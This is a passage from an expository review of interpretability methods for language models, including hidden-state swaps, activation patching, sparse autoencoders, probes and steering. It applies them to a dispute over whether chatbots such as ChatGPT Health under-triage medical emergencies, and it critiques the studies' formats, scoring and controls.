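Gao and colleagues added an untrained token to the end of each prompt as a place to intervene. The token's hidden states differed most between paired prompts in the middle layers. The researchers swapped those states within each pair, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B, and let the models write out their reasoning and answers. They tested the models on 17 MMLU subjects and MedQA-CH, a Chinese medical exam.

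| Model and test | "Correct" prompt, before | After swap | "Wrong" prompt, before | After swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.52% | 66.53% | 65.38% | 66.31% |
| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.12% | 80.26% | 74.36% | 77.45% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.47% | 69.21% | 68.74% | 72.36% |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.91% | 76.82% | 73.54% | 77.92% |

Swapping hidden states between two prompts changed the models' answers, so the states affect behaviour. But accuracy rose whichever prompt received the other's states. On the medical exam, for example, Qwen's accuracy with the "correct" prompt rose three points when it was given states from a prompt with lower accuracy. If the states carried the other prompt's decision, each prompt's accuracy should have moved towards the other's.

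The swapped state may combine useful information from both prompts, but voting might achieve much the same. On the medical exam, a vote across the two prompts without swapping scored 80.20% for Qwen and 78.90% for GLM. Combining the swapped runs of both prompts scored slightly higher, at 81.56% and 79.49%.

The scoring leaves other explanations open. Each figure combines two wordings of the instruction and counts a question as right only if both succeed, so accuracy would rise if the swap only made the answers to the two wordings agree more often. A reply also counts as correct if the model lists the right option as correct along with others. Gao and colleagues found that the swap increased the number of wrong options models rejected slightly more often than it decreased it, which is evidence against the idea that the models just listed more options.

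They compared the swap with substituting zeros or random states, but measured only how much the text of the reply changed. Without the accuracy under those controls, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the other prompt's state and how much from disturbing the model at that point.

### What a repair proves about the cause

A successful repair proves that the difference between the two runs at the patched point was enough to change the answer, but not that the edit first affected the model there. In the planet example, copying in the final token's clean state from a late enough layer would restore B whether the typo had first affected the model's representation of the question, the decision or the letter, because that state already contains the result of all the earlier computation.

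In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four small models to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7, then reworded the statements. Some rewrites kept the meaning, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Others reversed it, for instance by adding "not" to the statement that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate.

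The harmless rewrites shifted the smallest Gemma model's answers by 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, more than the 0.2 to 0.4 points from random sampling. Replacing "request" with "make a request for" had the smallest effect, and recasting sentences as "It is the vaccination certificate that..." had the largest, perhaps because that form suggests a contrast with something else the organisers might request.

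Huang and colleagues then copied hidden states from the original statement into the reworded one. Patching middle-to-late layers at the final token restored the original answer best, and the pattern was broadly similar for harmless rewrites and for reversals of meaning. When the meaning was reversed, the model had been right to change its answer, and the patch overwrote that correct answer just as it overwrote a mistaken one. The location where a patch restores the original answer therefore can't show whether an error occurred or where it arose. Huang and colleagues describe these sites as sufficient for restoration, not as the origin of the effect.

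The same caution applies to layer 54 in Qwen3-32B. Hu and colleagues applied pushes of equal length towards the clean state, which raised the correct answer's margin by 0.02 at layer 40 and 0.47 at layer 54. This shows where the answer is easiest to change, but the prompt rewrite may have affected the answer at a much earlier layer.

The earliest layer at which a patch repairs the answer is more informative than whether any layer does. If Olmo settles the position of its answer at layer 24 and the symbol at layer 29, patching the final token could help distinguish choosing the wrong option from expressing the right one incorrectly. A flip that a patch at layer 24 can repair probably involves the choice of option. If only patches from layer 29 onwards work, the model may have chosen the right option and then attached the wrong symbol. The test would need prompts with matching option orders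 and random controls at every layer, since an unstable answer could change whichever layer is patched, making any layer look like the source of the flip.

A failed repair doesn't rule out a cause either. The patch may have covered too few tokens, a backup component may have compensated, or the direction may have been wrong for that question. These possibilities could also explain the failed steering attempts in the medical triage dispute, which the next section describes.

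## Medical triage: one dispute tested from behaviour to hidden states

Triage is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. Researchers have used most of the methods described so far, including LLM judges, shuffled options, probes and interventions, in one dispute about triage by chatbots. It began when Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI's consumer health service under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

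The study tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, days after its launch. It used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and examination findings. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter: A to monitor the problem at home, B to see a doctor within weeks, C to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D to go to the emergency department. Three physicians chose the correct level for each case, accepting either of two neighbouring levels for half of them. Each of the 60 cases had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added an obstacle to care or a comment such as a friend's reassurance.

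D was the only correct answer in just four cases:

| Emergency case | Replies that under-triaged it |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The 51.6% therefore comes from two diagnoses, mostly asthma. If C had been acceptable for asthma, as it was for appendicitis, the rate would have been 5 of 64, or 8%. Ramaswamy and colleagues justify the label D by citing the patient's test results, which pointed to approaching respiratory failure. The symptoms-only version omits those results but keeps the label. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the service made no such error in 128 replies.

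The exam-style prompt told the service to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer suggested open-ended answers because a forced letter might hide hedging. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the format, tried no other prompts, and listed the forced choice as a limitation.

Even so, the letters seem to have matched what ChatGPT Health wrote. The prompt asked for an explanation before the letter, and the examples in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* agree with C. In one asthma reply, ChatGPT Health wrote that the attack did not "appear immediately life-threatening" because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it advised prompt medical evaluation. These examples are evidence against a scoring error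 and against the possibility that the model chose D but gave the wrong letter. They don't rule out that the exam-like instructions affected the decision itself.

### Forced letters and free text

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argued that the format had produced much of the reported failure. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested five commercial models on 17 scenarios of their own. On patient-style messages, the models were 63.6% accurate when they were given the exam-like instructions and had to answer with a letter, and 70.1% accurate when they replied freely and two LLM judges converted each reply into a triage level.

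The largest effect came from an asthma case that each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four runs, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered in free text, all three recommended it in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in every run in both formats.

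The 25 runs repeat a single prompt, so they are weak evidence about other asthma cases. Forcing the models to answer with a letter can't be the whole cause either. When the researchers cut the asthma message down to what a patient might type, each of the five models chose the emergency letter in all five runs. With a longer version in lay language, Opus never chose it, though it had done so in all five runs with the clinical wording.

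On prompts from the original study, the models' ranking reversed. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for all 32 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies, while Opus did so for 16. Opus missed 3 of the 16 variants that had no comment from another person and 13 of the 16 that included one. Adding such a comment is not a harmless edit, because a friend's false reassurance is new information, even though it is misleading.

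### The original cases in four formats

For a second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six commercial models on the original 60 cases. They rewrote each case as a message from a patient, keeping the facts, and a physician reviewed the rewrites. Average accuracy was:

| | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Free text now scored lower than letters, the reverse of the first study. The format made little difference with the original wording but a 5.7-point difference with the patient's wording. The studies used different cases, and the first removed the exam-like instructions and the forced letter together. The first also used A for emergencies, where this one used D, so any preference for a letter or position could have pushed the results in opposite directions.

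The next table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department in the four emergency cases. It gives both counts where the two judges disagreed about free-text answers.

| Emergency case | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
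| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | 16.7% | 20.8% | 35.4% | 50.0% |

The same models could therefore produce a rate near 17% or near the original 51.6%. Part of the range comes from scoring. Two judges labelled the same 24 free-text replies to the original wording, and the under-triage rate was 46% by one judge's labels and 25% by the other's.

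The replies show why the judges disagreed. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. All 48 labels below D in the patient-wording condition were C. In about 60% of all 720 free-text replies in that condition, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have.

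This may not be purely a scoring effect, though, because the models wrote a new reply for each format. A model that chose D when forced to pick a letter may have decided differently when it answered in prose. Asking each model to assign a letter to its own free-text advice would help separate scoring effects from changed decisions.

The benchmark's labels are also in doubt. A physician who audited a sample of replies rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed with the benchmark that the asthma cases required D. For the 15 contested replies reviewed a second time, the physician's own choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range less than half the time. Because the audit relied on one physician and a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it is stronger evidence that the labels are open to dispute than that the advice was safe.

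These results also don't show that ChatGPT Health's failures came from the format. The second study used only one of the 16 variants of each case. On that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies, the same symptoms-only asthma case that most of the other models missed. ChatGPT Health also ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most of those in the replication, so a difference in capability remains a possible explanation.

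Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept much of this. Their paper's title first attributed triage failure to evaluation format, "not model capability", but they later changed this to "not only model capability". They explain that their design shows that measured accuracy is sensitive to format, but not that the failures come from format instead of capability.

Other tests support the weaker claim. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues found that structured prompting lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's triage performance by 20.5% and raised Mistral 7B's by 15.4%. Newer models also still under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

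### Three open models and shuffled letters

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the hidden states of three open models to find where the format takes effect. They used the 60 cases in the patient's wording. The two prompts for each case were identical except that the letter version ended with an instruction and the four options, which together added 50 to 60 tokens.

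They also ran a permutation test, reassigning the letters to the four levels of care in all 23 other ways.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced letter, usual order | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Forced letter, average over shuffles | 69.8% | 78.9% | 72.8% |
| Free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |

Free text helped the smallest model and hurt the other two. The difference is statistically significant for both Gemma models but not for Qwen. An appendix also gives Qwen a lower free-text score, 37 of 60 (61.7%), and lists nine replies with no definite triage level. Those nine replies are enough to account for Qwen's whole deficit.

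The shuffles are the best evidence in the study for the output-mapping account. Changing which letter stood for which recommendation raised Gemma 4B's accuracy by almost 15 points, even though the case and the four recommendations stayed the same. A fixed preference for one letter doesn't explain this, because the model rarely kept the same letter across shuffles. It kept the same level of care about 64% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the other two models, so its decisions were also the least stable.

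The gain is weaker evidence about Gemma 4B's medical judgment. C is an acceptable answer in 38 of the 60 cases, so a model that always answered C would score 63.3%, more than Gemma 4B scored with letters in the usual order. In free text, Gemma 4B failed all eight cases in which only A was acceptable and all four emergencies. Its gain came mostly from cases in which it chose B when answering by letter but recommended C in free text. Free text seems to have moved its answers towards C, the most commonly accepted level, which could happen without a better reading of the case.

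For Gemma 12B, shuffling lowered accuracy slightly, but letter answers still scored about seven points higher than free text. The assignment of letters therefore can't explain that model's gap. The model's refusal to commit to an answer doesn't explain it either. Both judges found four free-text replies that made the level depend on missing information, but all four had counted as correct under the ordinary scoring.

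### Urgency in the hidden states

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then asked whether the format changes how a model represents the case. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features from a large dictionary. In the simplest form, the features *f* and the rebuilt state *h*′ are

*f* = ReLU(*h* · *W*₁ + *b*₁), *h*′ = *f* · *W*₂ + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate copy of *h* and limits how many features are active at once, in the hope that each active feature will have a recognisable meaning. The dictionaries held 16,384 features for the Gemma models and 65,536 for Qwen. The copies had errors of about 14% and 34%.

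In each model, the researchers picked three features that responded to medical text and rarely to other topics. One in Gemma 4B was most active on the word "blood" in "white blood cell". The medical features reacted almost identically in the letter and free-text prompts, while randomly chosen features of similar strength differed more between the two.

That similarity is partly guaranteed, because the case comes first in both prompts and the model processes text from left to right. Its hidden states on the shared text must match, apart from rounding and a difference in how Qwen's tokenizer splits the final question mark.

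Fraile Navarro and colleagues point this out and ran several checks. The medical features peaked inside the case description at least 98% of the time, while the random features tended to peak on the answer options. Within the case description alone, the medical and random features were equally stable. The researchers also redrew the random features 1,000 times and ran a comparison limited to features that were often active. These checks confirm that the medical features respond to clinical text and that the chosen random sample wasn't unusual, but they cannot show that a model would represent a case the same way if the answer format appeared before the case.

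The same limit applies to the urgency probes, which used the autoencoder features to predict whether the emergency department was an acceptable answer. The table gives their AUC for the letter prompt and then the free-text prompt.

| Where the probe reads | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case description | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.871 / 0.879 | 0.836 / 0.796 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

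The values in the top row are nearly equal because of the order of the prompt. Their being high is more informative, since it suggests that signs of urgency are available before the model reaches the instructions. But the 60 cases are 30 scenarios written twice, with the same correct triage level both times. The researchers tested each case with a probe trained on the other 59, so the probe tested on the symptoms-only asthma case had been trained on the asthma case with test results, and could do well by recognising the scenario. Holding out both versions together would remove this advantage.

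Fraile Navarro and colleagues interpret the lower values in the second row as urgency information fading where the letter is chosen. However, it fades about as much before a free-text answer, so the fading can't by itself explain why the two formats give different answers. The comparison also favours the case description, because the probe can use each feature's strongest response across some 250 tokens there, instead of its response at a single token. Qwen still chose an acceptable letter 75% of the time, although the probe at its last token was no better than chance. Qwen must have used information that this probe missed, perhaps by drawing on the case description again in its last few layers.

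A prompt that gave the answer instructions first would test the representation-shift account more fairly, because the format could then affect the hidden states of the case text. The researchers wrote such prompts but used them only to predict flips in Gemma 4B. A probe on the last token of the ordinary letter prompt predicted which cases would change between correct and incorrect when the model answered in free text instead, with an AUC of about 0.77. Moving the instructions to the front raised the AUC slightly, but weakened the prediction of flips between two letter prompts that worded the case differently. These results show that the position of the instructions affects the last token's hidden state, but not whether it also changes the representation of urgency.

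### What the last token contains

The medical features were completely inactive at the last token of the letter prompt in all 60 cases and all three models. This is not very surprising, since features that respond to medical words are unlikely to respond to the end of an instruction about letters.

To see what was active there, the researchers calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of each answer letter. They multiplied the feature's activity by the overlap between its direction and the letter's direction in the model's output step. In the Gemma models, more than 91% of the total came from features that peaked on the answer instructions and options. But the total includes features that raise all four letters' scores equally, which doesn't change which letter scores highest. Features that peak on the options could also carry the result of the model's medical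 reasoning, for example by marking the option it has selected.

A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a hidden state in words. One model is trained to write descriptions that a second model can use to rebuild the state. Anthropic researchers published the method in May 2026, and a version was available for Gemma 12B. In all 60 cases, the autoencoder's descriptions were mainly about medicine at the end of the case text, but mainly about the multiple-choice format, and secondarily about medicine, at the last token before the letter.

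This agrees with the feature results, but the researchers didn't collect descriptions of the last token in the free-text prompt, so there is nothing to compare it with. The descriptions can also be unreliable. A description taken at an option letter in a medical case mentioned a "moral/ethical dilemma". The two prompts' hidden states at the end of the case were the same apart from rounding, yet their descriptions matched word for word in only 17 of 60 cases.

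None of this shows which features cause the answer, so the researchers removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats in Gemma 4B. They also steered the hidden states away from the average letter prompt and towards the average free-text prompt. At most two of the 60 answers changed. Both moved from C to B in cases where either was acceptable, so accuracy did not change.

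However, removing the features changed the hidden state by only about 0.4% of its length on average, and the strongest steering changed it by 6.7%. Because these changes were so small, the unchanged answers are only weak evidence against the output-mapping account. The earlier results are also weak evidence for it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan a more direct test, patching hidden states between the two prompts at the last token.

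### Internal knowledge and triage action

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a much larger gap between what a model encodes and what it recommends. They gave 400 messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard, to Qwen2.5-7B and let it reply freely. By their count, it detected 45.1% of the hazards. A probe of its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. They subtract the detection rate from the AUC and describe the result as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

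The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model 70%.

Scoring explains much of what remains. A program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies that said "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator, so it was natural for the model to write about the patient in the third person. Refining the list of phrases raised the detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%, adding 40 hazards, just over half of the 79 that Qwen had supposedly missed. The original list also covered only doctors and emergencies, although 21 of the hazards concerned privacy.

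After this correction, the probe still catches more hazards than the model. It made 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have caught about 90% of the hazards, 17 percentage points more than the model.

But the probe may have separated the cases by how they were written rather than by whether they described danger. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised who had written the text would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so vocabulary and style could account for most of its success. As with the knowledge probes on TruthfulQA, a high score doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge that the model failed to use.

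Basu and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers reflect what the probe had found. Besides Qwen, they used Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. In Qwen, they changed sparse-autoencoder features or shifted the hidden state in the direction from its average in missed cases to its average in detected ones.

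| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set hazard features to their level in detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
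| Qwen: random push, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest push did more good than harm. At strength 5, the chosen direction also outperformed a random one, but strength 10 had no random control. Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably turn internal knowledge into correct answers.

The parser's errors weaken that conclusion too. The paper argues that they affect the original and altered replies equally and so don't bias the comparison. But if about half of the 79 replies counted as missing a hazard were already adequate, no intervention could correct them, and an intervention that only changed "the patient's provider" to "your provider" would count as a success. The intervention's direction came from the same faulty division into detected and missed cases, so it may partly encode that difference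 in phrasing.

The zeros for the autoencoder features are suspicious for another reason. Rebuilding a hidden state from an imperfect autoencoder would normally change at least some replies, even with random features, but Basu and colleagues report no change in any output. They suggest that later layers compensated, but a programming error that kept the edit from reaching the model would give the same result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues guarded against such an error in their experiment by checking that the edit took effect on every run.

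Basu and colleagues also propose using the probe as a separate alarm that sends risky cases to a person, which wouldn't require the model to act on its own hidden states. The alarm would have to work on ordinary patient messages, and only 12 of the study's 200 real messages contained a hazard.
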